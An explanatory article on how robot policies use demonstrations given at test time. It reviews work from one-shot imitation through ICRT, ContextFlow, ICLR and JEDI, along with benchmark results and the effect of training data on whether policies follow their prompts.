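# How robot policies adapt to new objects from demonstrations given at test time, and how far this has been shown to work

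## What does it mean for a robot to learn from a demonstration without retraining?

In-context imitation learning is a method by which a robot carries out a new task after receiving one or a few recordings of that task as input, with no further training. The neural network that controls the robot takes in the recording together with live camera images. The recording changes how the robot acts, but the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed. Robots have learned from recorded demonstrations since the 1980s, but the recordings normally serve as training data. People record a task many times, and engineers train the network on the results. Supplying the recording at test time, after training has ended, could reduce the number of demonstrations needed to one. It is still unclear how far a robot can adapt a single demonstration to a new situation. Adapting to a mug that has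 moved ten centimetres is easier than adapting to a mug of another shape, and a robot may be unable to perform a movement that it never made in training.

### Policies, observations and actions

Roboticists call the trained network that maps what a robot senses to what it does next a policy. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence, defines the policy's inputs and outputs in a typical way. An observation consists of images from several cameras plus the current configuration of the robot's joints. An action is a command to the joints or to the end effector, the gripper or hand at the end of the arm. The policy predicts a short run of future actions, called an action chunk. Often the robot executes only the first part of a chunk before the policy receives new images and predicts again.

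Most policies learn skills by imitation. In a demonstration, a person does the task, usually by steering the robot's arm, while the system records the sequence of observations and actions. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict which action followed each observation, adjusting the weights until the predictions are close to the demonstrator's actions. The method is easy to apply because nobody has to define success, but small errors can compound and carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

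A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. Engineers adapt that network to output robot actions, and a user then instructs it in words, such as "clean up the kitchen". This is still the standard design for large robot models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) uses the term for the model that Google DeepMind released in November.

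Researchers score a policy by its success rate, the fraction of its attempts at a task, called rollouts, that succeed. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) scores each rollout as 0 or 1 and averages the scores. Some papers instead report task progress, which gives partial credit, so the two kinds of percentage can't be compared directly. Rollouts on real robots are slow, so samples are small. In one of their benchmarks, Gao and colleagues ran five rollouts per condition for each model. A policy that succeeds in four of five rollouts could, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. A ten-point difference between two policies therefore often means little unless it comes from results pooled across many conditions.

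### Where the demonstration goes

A policy that takes demonstrations as input computes

p(next actions | current observation, demonstrations)

that is, the probability of each possible run of next actions, given what the robot senses now and the recordings that it has received. A language-instructed policy has the same form with the instruction in the last place. Ai and colleagues write this last input as a general "context", and train by raising the probability of the recorded actions given the observation and the context. Nothing in the mathematics restricts that context to words.

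Fine-tuning puts the same recordings to a different use. Write θ for the weights before the new task arrives:

- With a demonstration prompt, the policy computes p(next actions | current observation, demonstrations) using θ, and θ is the same afterwards.
- With fine-tuning, further training on the demonstrations turns θ into new weights θ′. The policy then computes p(next actions | current observation) using θ′, and the demonstrations themselves can go in the bin.

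The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompting from fine-tuning by where the robot stores information about the task. A prompted policy reverts to its earlier behaviour as soon as the recording is removed from its input, while a fine-tuned policy keeps the task until someone restores the old weights. Prompting also needs no training run between the demonstration and the robot's attempt. However, a prompted policy can only use the recording in ways that its training prepared it for, whereas fine-tuning can in principle teach the policy actions it would never otherwise have produced.

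### A mug, a cube and two bowls

In an invented example of the formula, a table holds a mug, a cube, a red bowl and a blue bowl. The policy can already pick things up and put them down, but the camera image alone doesn't show which object should go in which bowl. A person steers the arm through one demonstration, putting the mug in the blue bowl and then the cube in the red one. Someone then moves every object to a new place and adds the recording to the policy's input.

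At the first step, the gripper is empty and both objects are on the table. This resembles the start of the recording, when the arm reached for the mug, so the policy should give high probability to actions that reach for the mug. Those actions have to aim at the mug's current position, because replaying the recorded commands would miss it. The policy therefore needs the recording to determine which object to take and the current observation to determine where it is. Once the mug is in the blue bowl, the scene resembles a later part of the recording, and the cube becomes the likely target.

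If the person had instead put the mug in the red bowl and the cube in the blue one, the robot should act differently, even though its weights and the camera image are the same. Swapping in a conflicting demonstration like this is also one way to check that a policy uses its prompt and hasn't just memorised one arrangement.

A single demonstration can be ambiguous. Suppose the demonstrator uses the blue bowl, which is on the left, and the two bowls then swap places. The robot could choose either the blue bowl or the bowl now on the left, and its choice depends on patterns in the policy's training data. A second demonstration with the bowls swapped, or a two-word instruction such as "blue bowl", would resolve the ambiguity.

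Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, point out that an instruction usually specifies what to do but leaves out much of how to do it. Their examples of things that are easier to show than to describe include a drawing, a preferred way of folding a garment and a type of grasp. A person can easily ask for a mug to be lifted by its handle, but will struggle to describe a particular curve to be drawn on a whiteboard.

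### From one-shot imitation to in-context learning

The conditional form goes back to *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), which wrote the policy as π(a | o, d), for an action given an observation and a demonstration. The paper trains this policy by ordinary behaviour cloning, with the demonstration as an extra input. Each training example uses two demonstrations of the same task from different starting positions. The network receives the whole of the first demonstration and an observation from one moment in the second, and it is trained to output the action the demonstrator took at that moment. Because the objects start in different places, copying the actions from the first demonstration gives the wrong answer, and the network does better by extracting the task from it.

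Each task in Duan and colleagues' study was to stack two to ten blocks into a specified arrangement of towers. They used 140 arrangements for training and held out 43 for testing. A scripted controller supplied 1,000 demonstrations per training task. The team measured success on each task over 100 starting configurations, each with a demonstration the policy had not seen in training. On short tasks, the policy did equally well, with nearly perfect success, whether it received the full demonstration or only its final state. On longer tasks, it did better with the full demonstration, even though the final state completely identified the task. Duan and colleagues suggest that a policy that sees only the finished towers may struggle to work out which block to stack first, which the full demonstration shows.

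The experiment tested a narrow kind of novelty. The policy received the coordinates of the blocks and no images, every object was a block, and every step put one block on another, so a held-out task was a new arrangement of familiar moves. Duan and colleagues also preferred demonstrations to language because computers could not yet understand detailed instructions and because some tasks are hard to describe. The first reason is much weaker now, but Patel and colleagues make much the same point as the second nine years later.

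Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, took the other route and let the single demonstration change the weights. Their method looks for starting weights θ from which one small correction is enough. For each training task it takes two demonstrations. On the first it computes

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where L measures the gap between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which that gap grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. It then measures how well θ′ predicts the actions in the second demonstration, and adjusts the original θ to make that result better. After many tasks, θ is a point from which one demonstration of a new task moves the policy most of the way.

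Finn and colleagues worked from camera images and tested on a real robot. A PR2 arm, already holding an item, had to place it in the right container and ignore two others. The item and the containers were all absent from training. Over 72 trials, their method succeeded 90% of the time. A recurrent network that took the demonstration as input succeeded 25% of the time, which is no better than choosing among the three containers at random. Finn and colleagues attribute the network's poor result to the small training set of about 1,300 demonstrations. In their simulated pushing tasks, with 9,200 demonstrations, the gap was much smaller, with their method at 86% and the recurrent network at 78%. This suggests that feeding demonstrations in as input needs a lot of training data, which robotics did not have in 2017.

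Both papers describe their work as one-shot, a term that still causes confusion. As Huang and colleagues observe, it specifies how much teaching the robot receives but not where the robot stores what it learns. Only Duan and colleagues' approach keeps the weights fixed.

The term "in-context learning" comes from research on language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights trained to predict the next piece of text. They compared three ways of giving it a task such as translating English into French. In the zero-shot setting, the model receives only an instruction. The one-shot setting adds one worked example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. The weights don't change in any of these settings, whereas fine-tuning updates them using thousands of examples.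 Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" to describe this use of the input, and credited the practice to earlier work on GPT-2.

The analogy with robots is close, with worked examples corresponding to demonstrations and the next word to the next action chunk. It is weaker for training, because Duan and colleagues built pairs of demonstrations so that the network had to use one to predict the other, while GPT-3 acquired the ability from ordinary text that had not been arranged for this purpose. Brown and colleagues also left open whether the model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one it saw in training, and the same uncertainty applies to robot policies. Patel and colleagues trace these early papers forward to ICRT, a transformer policy that takes raw robot demonstrations as its prompt and runs on a real robot. The next section explains how it works.

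### What "unseen" can mean

Claims about new tasks are hard to compare because papers use "unseen task" in very different senses. At least seven things can be new at test time, relative to the training data.

| What is new | Meaning | On the example table |
|---|---|---|
| Object instance | Another object of a familiar kind | A taller mug with a square handle |
| Object category | A kind of object absent from training | A ladle in place of the mug |
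| Layout | Familiar objects in new positions | The two bowls change places |
| Scene | New surroundings, lighting or clutter | The same objects in another kitchen |
| Robot body | A different arm, gripper or hand | A five-fingered hand does the placing |
| Primitive | A basic type of movement absent from training | Pouring, after training only on picking and placing |
| Order of steps | Familiar steps in a new sequence | The cube goes first, then the mug |

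Gao and colleagues divide changes more finely, into 22 kinds. They sort these by whether a change affects the images, the instruction or the actions that an expert would need to take. Recolouring the bowl alters only the images, while making the mug twice as wide also alters the grasp. They leave out reordered steps because they concentrate on short tasks.

*Zero-WAM* (2026) reports a policy that watches a video of a person doing a task and then attempts it. On seven simulated tasks it had never practised, the policy succeeded 47% of the time, against 17% and 11% for two comparison policies. The tasks include new objects and containers, new objects with moving parts, and new long sequences, so the average does not show which kind of novelty the policy can handle. The gain reflects a change in pretraining as well as the video. The paper calls the test "zero-shot" although the policy receives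 an example, an ambiguity that Brown and colleagues had warned about in 2020.

A language-instructed policy can sometimes handle unfamiliar situations without a demonstration, and this is the baseline that demonstration prompts need to beat. The easiest case is a new object of a familiar type. *τ* (2026), which adds touch sensing to a vision-language-action model, reports 95% success at wiping a whiteboard with the eraser used in training and 90% with two new erasers. Success at inserting a USB drive fell from 40% to an average of 30% on two new drives. The new objects differed mainly in look and surface texture, so these results provide little evidence about new shapes.

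Robot policies can work with new categories when the movement is familiar. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites a vision-language-action model that could "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because it had learned the face from web pretraining and the movement from robot data. Policies can also work in entirely new scenes. *π0.5* (2025), an earlier Physical Intelligence model, was tested only in places absent from its training data, including three real homes. Added clutter can still reduce success. In the *τ* experiments, unfamiliar objects around the USB port cut the success rate from 40% to 20% in one arrangement and to 25% in another.

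Results on new robot bodies are more recent. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot that had no laundry folding in its training data, and did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at steering that robot. The training data did include folding on other robots, so only the combination of task and robot was new. Other systems need time to adapt. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that moving Gemini Robotics 2 to an entirely new body takes a few hours.

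Robot policies that follow language instructions are weakest at new movements. In 885 rollouts with three open-source vision-language-action models, Gao and colleagues found that the models struggled with most kinds of change, but generally coped better when only the images differed than when the robot had to act differently. Among the visual changes, the exception was a changed camera angle, which the models handled poorly. Patel and colleagues likewise judge that language-instructed policies adapt to some new objects and surroundings but rarely to new low-level actions. Ye and colleagues give the example of untying a shoelace, which such a policy fails to do if its robot data doesn't include that skill. A demonstration is not the only possible remedy. Ye and colleagues' own model still takes a language instruction, but predicts future video along with the actions, and it made more than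 twice the average progress of leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new environments.

A person can guide a robot through a new order of steps by saying each one aloud. Ai and colleagues got π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer this way, a task new to it. To make the robot do the whole task unaided, they then fine-tuned a second, higher-level policy on the record of that coaching to issue the instructions.

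## How does a policy network use a demonstration to choose its next action?

An end-to-end policy uses a single network to turn a demonstration and the current camera view into motion. The demonstration consists of raw images, gripper positions and commands. Some other robot systems have a separate step that finds an object, such as a mug, in the demonstration and matches it to the one on the table, but an end-to-end policy must learn any such matching during training.

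### ICRT: the demonstration as the start of a sequence

The In-Context Robot Transformer (ICRT), from *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), continues a robot recording the way GPT-3 continues a text. It turns each time step into two tokens, the vectors that a transformer takes as input. The state token combines the images from a side camera and a wrist camera with the gripper's position, and the action token contains the command that followed. A demonstration becomes a sequence of alternating states and actions, and the robot's own attempt continues the sequence where the demonstration ends.

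The transformer is causal, meaning each position's calculation can use only that position and earlier ones. It combines information from these positions through attention, a weighted average in which the weights depend on how well each earlier token matches the current one. The current state token can therefore draw on every state and action in the demonstration, and on everything the robot has done so far in this attempt. A small output network converts the result into the next 16 actions.

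For training, Fu and colleagues shuffled the recordings of each task, joined them end to end and cut out stretches of 512 steps, each usually holding up to five recordings of one task. They marked the first one or more recordings in each stretch as the prompt and computed the loss, the average gap between predicted and recorded actions, only on what came after it. When they also included the prompt in the loss, the policy's score in their robot tests fell from 79.2% to 22.5%. They suggest that the network has to predict the prompt's actions largely from the camera image, which may train it to predict actions without using the demonstrations.

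The tests covered pick-and-place and poking, two of the six primitives in the training data, with six tasks for each. The robot tried each task once at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 60 trials. In poking, the number of distractors rose from zero to four. In pick-and-place, it rose from zero to three over the first four levels, and the fifth level added a second container in which the object didn't belong. The robot received one demonstration, recorded with the scene arranged differently. A correct pick earned half a point and a correct placement earned a full point, so the pick-and-place scores don't show the share of tasks completed.

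| Policy | What specifies the task | Pick-and-place | Poking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRT | One demonstration | 65.0% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Goal-conditioned policy | Image of the finished scene | 33.3% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Octo | Words and a goal image | 5.0% | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| OpenVLA | Words | 11.7% | 3.3% | 7.5% |

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Octo and OpenVLA, which were leading general-purpose policies in 2024, for the comparison. The goal-conditioned policy is the more useful baseline, but the poking result overstates ICRT's advantage over it. A scene looks much the same before and after a poke, so the goal image provides almost no information. Pick-and-place is the fairer comparison, and there the demonstration roughly doubled the score.

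Six of the twelve tasks that Fu and colleagues call unseen used target objects from the training data, such as a yellow cube and a blue bear, and only the pairing of movement and object was new. The other six used a radish, a blue sponge and two toy dogs that were absent from training. Averaging their per-task scores gives 78.3% for the familiar objects and 80.0% for the new ones. Thirty trials per group can't rule out a moderate drop with new objects, but there is no sign of one. Poking also requires very little adaptation to shape, since the closed gripper only has to touch the right object.

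ICRT struggled to tell which object to grasp when a distractor had the same colour as the target but a different shape. It seems to rely heavily on colour to pick its target, which would make a radish among cubes an easier test than a red apple among red balls. Fu and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the vision encoder, the part that converts images to vectors, which they kept frozen while training the rest of the policy.

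### The Behavior Prompting Policy: finding the matching moment

ICRT mixes the demonstration and the live attempt in one sequence, which makes it hard to see what the demonstration contributes. Patel and colleagues keep them apart in their Behavior Prompting Policy, which works in four steps:

1. It cuts the demonstration into chunks of about one second. Each chunk keeps one camera image and one reading of the robot's position, plus all the actions up to the next chunk.
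2. Attention pooling, a learned weighted average, merges the contents of each chunk into a single vector. A twenty-second demonstration becomes about twenty vectors, which the policy computes once and stores.
3. The current camera view draws information from these vectors by cross-attention, which is attention from one sequence to another.
4. A diffusion decoder receives the result together with the current view. It starts from random numbers and removes the noise in 16 rounds until a run of actions remains.

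Researchers train the policy network on pairs of recordings of the same task, as Duan and colleagues did in 2017. The recordings have no labels matching moments in one to moments in the other.

Cross-attention is the step that connects the two scenes. The network turns the current view into a vector q, the query, and turns each chunk i into two vectors, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then computes

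w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

output = Σ_i w_i v_i

where d is the number of entries in q. The weights w_i are positive and add up to one. A chunk whose key resembles the query gets a large weight, so the output consists mostly of that chunk's value.

The earlier mug demonstration can be cut into three chunks, each represented by a two-entry vector with values invented for this example. The first entry is 2 while the mug stands on the table and −2 once it is in the blue bowl. The second entry is 2 while the gripper holds the mug.

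| Chunk | Key | What the value encodes | Weight when the gripper holds the mug, q = (0, 2) | Weight after the mug slips back onto the table, q = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the table | (2, 0) | Reach for the mug | 0.053 | 0.941 |
| Mug in the gripper | (0, 2) | Carry it to the blue bowl | 0.894 | 0.056 |
| Mug in the blue bowl | (−2, 0) | Reach for the cube | 0.053 | 0.003 |

For q = (0, 2), the products q·k are 0, 4 and 0. Dividing by √2 and taking exponentials gives 1, 16.9 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.05, 0.89 and 0.05. The output is therefore mostly "carry it to the blue bowl". If the mug slips, the query changes, so the output changes even though the demonstration is the same. The real policy uses much longer vectors, with entries determined by training, and repeats the operation in six layers.

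Patel and colleagues plotted these weights during attempts at held-out tasks and found much the same behaviour. On drawing tasks, the largest weights moved steadily through the demonstration as the drawing progressed. On simulated tabletop tasks, they jumped from one event to the next, such as the next object to grasp or the place to put it.

The drawing tasks come from DrawAnything, a benchmark in which the policy copies a line drawing onto a board set at a different angle from the board in the demonstration. The simulated version has 2,000 computer-generated drawings for training and 50 drawn by a person for testing, with one demonstration for each attempt. When the team restored the canvas to an earlier state during one attempt, the attention jumped back from chunk 11 to chunk 7, which matched what was left of the drawing, and then moved forward again.

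The Behavior Prompting Policy recovered only partially after three seconds of its progress were erased. Its drawing error, roughly the average distance in pixels between the drawn and intended lines, rose from 3.35 to 8.83. The same disturbance raised the error of an adapted version of ICRT from 5.07 to 15.54. The Behavior Prompting Policy keeps only a short window of recent observations, while ICRT keeps the whole attempt in its input, which after the erasure includes strokes that are no longer on the canvas.

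Attention weights show which part of the recording enters the calculation, but they don't show what the policy takes from it. Patel and colleagues tested that by removing parts of the prompt:

- The camera images were indispensable, because without them the policy had nothing to match against the current view.
- Removing the recorded actions made new drawings less accurate. Removing the cursor's position did no harm, since the cursor is visible in the images.
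- With fewer than one image per second, the policy struggled to follow new drawings.
- Faults in the demonstration did moderate damage. Slowing it by a quarter raised the error from 3.43 to 3.64, and a shaky line raised it to 3.69. Three inserted pauses raised it to 4.26, perhaps because a pause adds chunks that match the current view but show no movement.

A policy that received only a picture of the finished drawing had about five times the error. Drawing favours demonstrations, though, because the robot has to reproduce the path itself. A robot can take many paths to put a mug in a bowl, and a picture of the result shows most of what matters.

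In these experiments, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, the demonstration and the attempt involve the same objects in the same scene, and only the positions of the objects or the angle of the board differ. The evidence for the lookup therefore leaves open whether the attention would still find the right moment if the demonstration showed a mug and the robot had a ladle in front of it.

### Turning the match into a movement

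On undisturbed drawings, the Behavior Prompting Policy had an error of 3.43 pixels, against 5.07 for ICRT. Most of this gap comes from the policy's diffusion decoder rather than its separate prompt encoder. When Patel and colleagues replaced the decoder with the kind of output that ICRT uses, the error rose to 4.84 pixels, so the decoder accounts for 1.41 pixels of the 1.64-pixel gap.

ICRT's output network outputs a single prediction for each action, and training pulls that prediction towards the middle of the recorded actions. If some demonstrators go left around an obstacle and others go right, the middle path runs into the obstacle. A diffusion decoder can produce either path because it starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different results.

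Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFlow*, use a related method called flow matching. Let a be the recorded action, ε a random number and s a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The mixture

a_s = (1 − s)ε + s·a

starts as pure noise and ends as the action, and it moves at the constant velocity a − ε. The network learns to predict that velocity from the mixture, the current observation and the demonstration. To act, it starts from noise and takes ten steps of one tenth each. If the noise is −1 and the right command is 3, the velocity is 4 and each step adds 0.4. ContextFlow does this for 50 future actions at once.

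Ding and colleagues ran their main tests in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that groups tabletop tasks into suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot moves a bowl from different places to a plate, and in the Object suite it puts different groceries in a basket. They trained on eight tasks from each suite and tested on the other two, with 50 attempts per task. ContextFlow succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on the held-out tasks of these two suites, and ICRT in 38.5%.

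Those two policies differ in too many ways for the gap in their scores to show much about flow matching. Ding and colleagues built a control that starts from the same pretrained robot model, π0, but outputs actions as discrete tokens, each depending on those before it. The control scored 53.5%, and a plain version of ContextFlow scored 64.0%. In one two-stage task, the two kinds of policy strayed equally far from the expert's path for the first 30 steps, then the control's error grew faster. That fits the idea that early mistakes spread when a policy outputs actions token by token. This idea is a weaker explanation for ICRT's low score, because ICRT outputs continuous actions in blocks of 16.

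Decoders rank differently across studies. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a diffusion decoder reached 33.5% even after five times as much training, while ICRT's type of output reached 58.0%. In the drawing experiments, the order was reversed. π0 was trained with flow matching, so a policy that starts from its weights has an advantage with that method and perhaps a disadvantage with others.

The rest of ContextFlow's gain, from 64.0% to 73.5%, came with compression. A demonstration can last 800 steps. The policy samples images at 8 moments and positions and actions at 128, then compresses them into 128 vectors for a robot with two cameras. Unlike the lookup in the Behavior Prompting Policy, this happens before the policy receives the current view, so it can't recover discarded information that would have been useful later.

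ContextFlow also receives a written instruction, and removing it lowered success to 64.5%. Removing the images from the demonstration lowered success to 45.0%, and removing the positions and actions lowered it to 29.0%. The policy clearly relies more on the recorded movement than on the written instruction.

In one held-out task, the robot had to put a carton of milk, an object of a new shape, in the basket. The carton has a higher grasp point than most of the training objects that stood in the same area. ICRT kept closing its gripper at about the average training height and succeeded in 4% of attempts. ContextFlow moved its grasp upwards and succeeded in 76%. π0, given a language instruction but no demonstration, succeeded in 46%. The demonstration shows the right height, but the camera image also shows a tall carton, so these results don't establish which of them ContextFlow used.

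Across six tasks on a real two-armed robot, ContextFlow succeeded in 25 of 60 attempts, π0 with language instructions in 16, and ICRT in 2. The pear, the orange juice and the red pen were in the training data, but had been picked up with the other hand. The egg differed from the training data only in colour. The kiwi and the banana were new objects, and ContextFlow put each in the basket in four of ten attempts.

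### Predicting the path before the action

In a cluttered scene, the opening movement of a demonstration can fit several goals. For example, an arm moving left may be heading for any of the objects there. The policy ICLR (Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making the intended movement explicit. It keeps ICRT's architecture and adds one kind of token, containing five points in the side camera's image that mark where the gripper will be at evenly spaced moments between now and the end of the task. For pick-and-place, the points correspond roughly to approaching the object, grasping it, carrying it and putting it down.

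In a recording, the points can come from later frames. On the real robot, Nguyen and colleagues used Molmo2, an open vision-language model, to locate the gripper in each image. The policy receives demonstrations with these paths included. At every step of its own attempt, it first predicts a path to the end of the task and then an action that fits the path. During training, the researchers hid a random share of the paths in the target recordings so that the policy would also work with poor or missing paths. As a result, the same network can skip the path prediction at test time.

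The real-robot tests followed Fu and colleagues' design, with 12 held-out tasks, ten attempts per task and up to several distractors. The simulated tests used 18 held-out LIBERO tasks.

| Policy | Paths in the demonstration | Path predicted before acting | Real poking | Real pick-and-place | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRT | No | No | 48.3% | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Variant without paths in the prompt | No | Yes | 51.7% | 40.8% | 27.2% |
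| ICLR | Yes | Yes | 71.7% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| ICLR, prediction skipped | Yes | No | 65.0% | 46.7% | 54.1% |

Including the paths in the demonstration helped both in simulation and on the real robot. Predicting a path before each action helped on the real robot, but in simulation the policy did much better without it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that object positions vary little in LIBERO, so the policy can get the benefit of path prediction during training, while a badly predicted path still makes the action worse. Part of ICLR's advantage therefore seems to come from training the network to predict paths rather than from predicting them at test time.

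Three of the target objects, a monkey, a lion and a potato, were absent from training. Averaged across tasks, ICLR scored 70.0% when poking these objects and 73.3% when poking familiar ones. In pick-and-place, which again gave half a point for a correct pick, it scored 53.3% with the new objects and 66.7% with familiar ones. Each average comes from only 30 attempts, so the larger gap in pick-and-place is only suggestive, but a new shape should also matter more for grasping than for poking.

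The predicted paths show whether a policy chose the wrong target or failed to act on the right one. Nguyen and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts at each of two tasks, pick-and-place and poking. The path led to the wrong object or container in 40% of the pick-and-place failures, and to the wrong object in 45% of the poking failures. In the rest, the policy had the right target but missed it, dropped it or failed to grasp it. Interpreting the demonstration better would therefore fix fewer than half of these failures.

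### Following the demonstration or falling back on training

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, and Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, later retrained ICRT and ContextFlow and tested them on other held-out LIBERO tasks. The success rates they report with one demonstration are hard to reconcile with each other or with the original ones. The Goal suite in these tests has ten different goals in one shared scene.

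| Test by | Held-out tasks per suite | ICRT: Spatial / Object / Goal | ContextFlow: Spatial / Object / Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 2 | 27.0% / 50.0% / 1.0% | 64.0% / 83.0% / 0.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 | 4.9% / 64.2% / 0.9% | 4.7% / 73.6% / 3.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | 4 | 58.5% / 44.6% / 24.6% | 85.6% / 76.4% / 56.5% |

Part of the spread must come from the choice of tasks. In Ding and colleagues' Object suite, ICRT succeeded in 4% of attempts with the milk and 96% with a can of tomato sauce, so an average over two to four tasks can vary widely depending on which are included. Differences in training probably also contribute. A single percentage from this benchmark is therefore weak evidence, even when it shows a new policy beating ICRT.

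The Goal suite is the most informative because a policy can't infer the task from the starting image. Xu and colleagues ran a controlled version with three held-out goals: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting it on a plate. Attempts at all three goals began from the same set of images. Only the demonstration changed, except that ContextFlow also received the matching instruction. In 180 attempts each, ICRT reached the demonstrated goal 0.6% of the time, ICLR 0.0% and ContextFlow 4.4%. The same policies succeeded in 85.7% to 90.0% of attempts when given demonstrations of goals from their training data. In 87 of its 180 attempts at the held-out goals, ContextFlow completed a training goal instead.

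A much simpler method did better, reaching the demonstrated goal in 48.3% of attempts. At each step, it finds the moment in the demonstration whose image most resembles the current one and repeats the action recorded there, with no training on robot data. This is the same lookup as in the worked example, but with all the weight on a single chunk. It probably benefits from the small variation in object positions in LIBERO, but the trained policies had the same recording in their input and failed to use it. Xu and colleagues did not test the Behavior Prompting Policy, which was trained on around 300 tasks in a version of this scene, compared with seven in their own training.

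Liang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training objective. They built a policy with a ContextFlow-style compressor and trained it, as usual, only to predict actions. They then tested it in the shared Goal scene without an instruction, giving it a demonstration of a goal other than its default. It reached the demonstrated goal in 34.1% of attempts. A policy can reduce its action loss by using any information that predicts the action, and during training the name of a familiar task is often enough.

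Their remedy, JEDI, trains the compressor on a second task, in which the network uses the compressed demonstration and the current view to predict how the scene will look at the next key moment, such as when the gripper closes. This alone raised the rate to only 46.3%, because much of that future image can be predicted from the current one without any demonstration. Liang and colleagues then penalized predictions that did not get worse when they substituted a demonstration of a different task, or of the same task done in a different way. This raised the rate to 74.9%.

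The change also affected how the robot did the task. The average error in grasp height on the milk carton fell from 4.1 to 2.0 centimetres between networks that differed only in their training objective. When two demonstrations differed only in which of two objects came first, the robot followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of attempts, compared with 52.2% for the policy trained on actions alone.

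## What must the training data contain before a policy follows its demonstration?

Liang and colleagues made their policy use its prompt by adding a penalty to the training objective. Training data can have the same effect if each scene allows several tasks. Suppose every recording of a table with a mug and a bowl shows the mug going into the bowl. The camera image is then enough to predict the actions, so a policy that ignores the demonstration fits the data as well as one that uses it. Fu and colleagues call this a shortcut. They point out that many recordings in DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from several organisations, come from scenes where the robot can do only one task.

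### How much a demonstration can lower the loss

A common training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gave the recorded action. On the table with one task, the image alone can bring p close to 1 and the loss close to 0, so the demonstration has almost nothing to improve. Suppose instead that, from the same starting image, half the recordings start with the mug and half with a cube. Without the demonstration, the policy can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, which the demonstration can reduce to 0.

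Averaged over the training data, the most that the demonstration can save is

I(A; D | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, D)

where A is the next action, O the current observation, D the demonstration, and H the average uncertainty that remains. This quantity is the conditional mutual information, and it is close to zero when each scene allows one task.

The saving can be small even in a scene with several tasks. If nine recordings in ten start with the mug, it is 0.33, compared with 0.69 when both tasks are equally common. The saving also applies only while the task is in doubt, because once the gripper is closing on the mug, the image shows which object comes first. If the task is in doubt for ten steps in every hundred, the average saving per step is about 0.07, even when both tasks are equally common.

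Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, described this problem for networks that learn from examples in general. They define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

which means that, given the test input x and the weights θ, the examples D have no effect on the prediction ŷ. In one of their illustrations, a network sees a picture of an object and must report how far the object has turned from its reference position. The examples show what the reference position is. If there are few training objects, the network can store all their reference positions in its weights and ignore the examples. It then works on new pictures of the same objects but fails on a new object. Yin and colleagues found that this often happened both to networks that take examples as input and to networks that adjust their weights to them, the approach Finn and colleagues used for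 robots.

In image classification, researchers can easily keep a model from ignoring its examples by shuffling the labels between training tasks. If dogs are class 1 in one task and class 4 in another, no fixed answer is always right. A robotics team can't shuffle how a mug has to be grasped, but it can record several different tasks from the same starting scene.

### What happened when ICRT's training data changed

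Fu and colleagues designed ICRT's main dataset to discourage the shortcut. It contains 1,098 demonstrations of 29 tasks, and every scene allows more than two tasks. They also took about 2,000 demonstrations from DROID, grouped them by similar written instructions, and kept only groups of at least four so that the recordings could serve as prompts for one another. They trained ICRT first on the DROID subset and then on the multi-task scenes. The table compares this with other ways of training the same network, using the 60 real-robot trials described in the previous section.

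| Training | Pick-and-place | Poking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID subset only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both datasets mixed in one stage | 13.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Multi-task scenes only | 76.7% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| DROID subset, then multi-task scenes (ICRT) | 65.0% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| ICRT with loss also on the prompt | 21.7% | 23.3% | 22.5% |

The 0% result is weaker evidence for the shortcut than it looks. Fu and colleagues recorded the multi-task scenes on their own robot, with some of the objects they later used for testing, while the DROID recordings came from elsewhere. A policy whose only problem was ignoring its prompt should also have succeeded sometimes, particularly in the trials with no distractors. The policy failed all 60 trials, which suggests it had trouble controlling the robot in an unfamiliar setting, whether or not it used the demonstration.

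The run that mixed both datasets is more informative because the policy did train on the test robot and the familiar objects. Fu and colleagues sampled every task equally often, so with 200 tasks from DROID and 29 from their own scenes, only about one training example in eight came from a scene built to make the prompt necessary. The policy failed to respond to prompts, but it was also learning more slowly, so longer training might have helped.

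The low score with loss on the prompt is also consistent with the shortcut, because that loss may train the policy to act without the demonstration even when the scene allows several tasks.

DROID seems to have been of limited use. Adding it as a first stage raised the average by six points, but poking improved while pick-and-place got worse. Each figure comes from only 30 trials.

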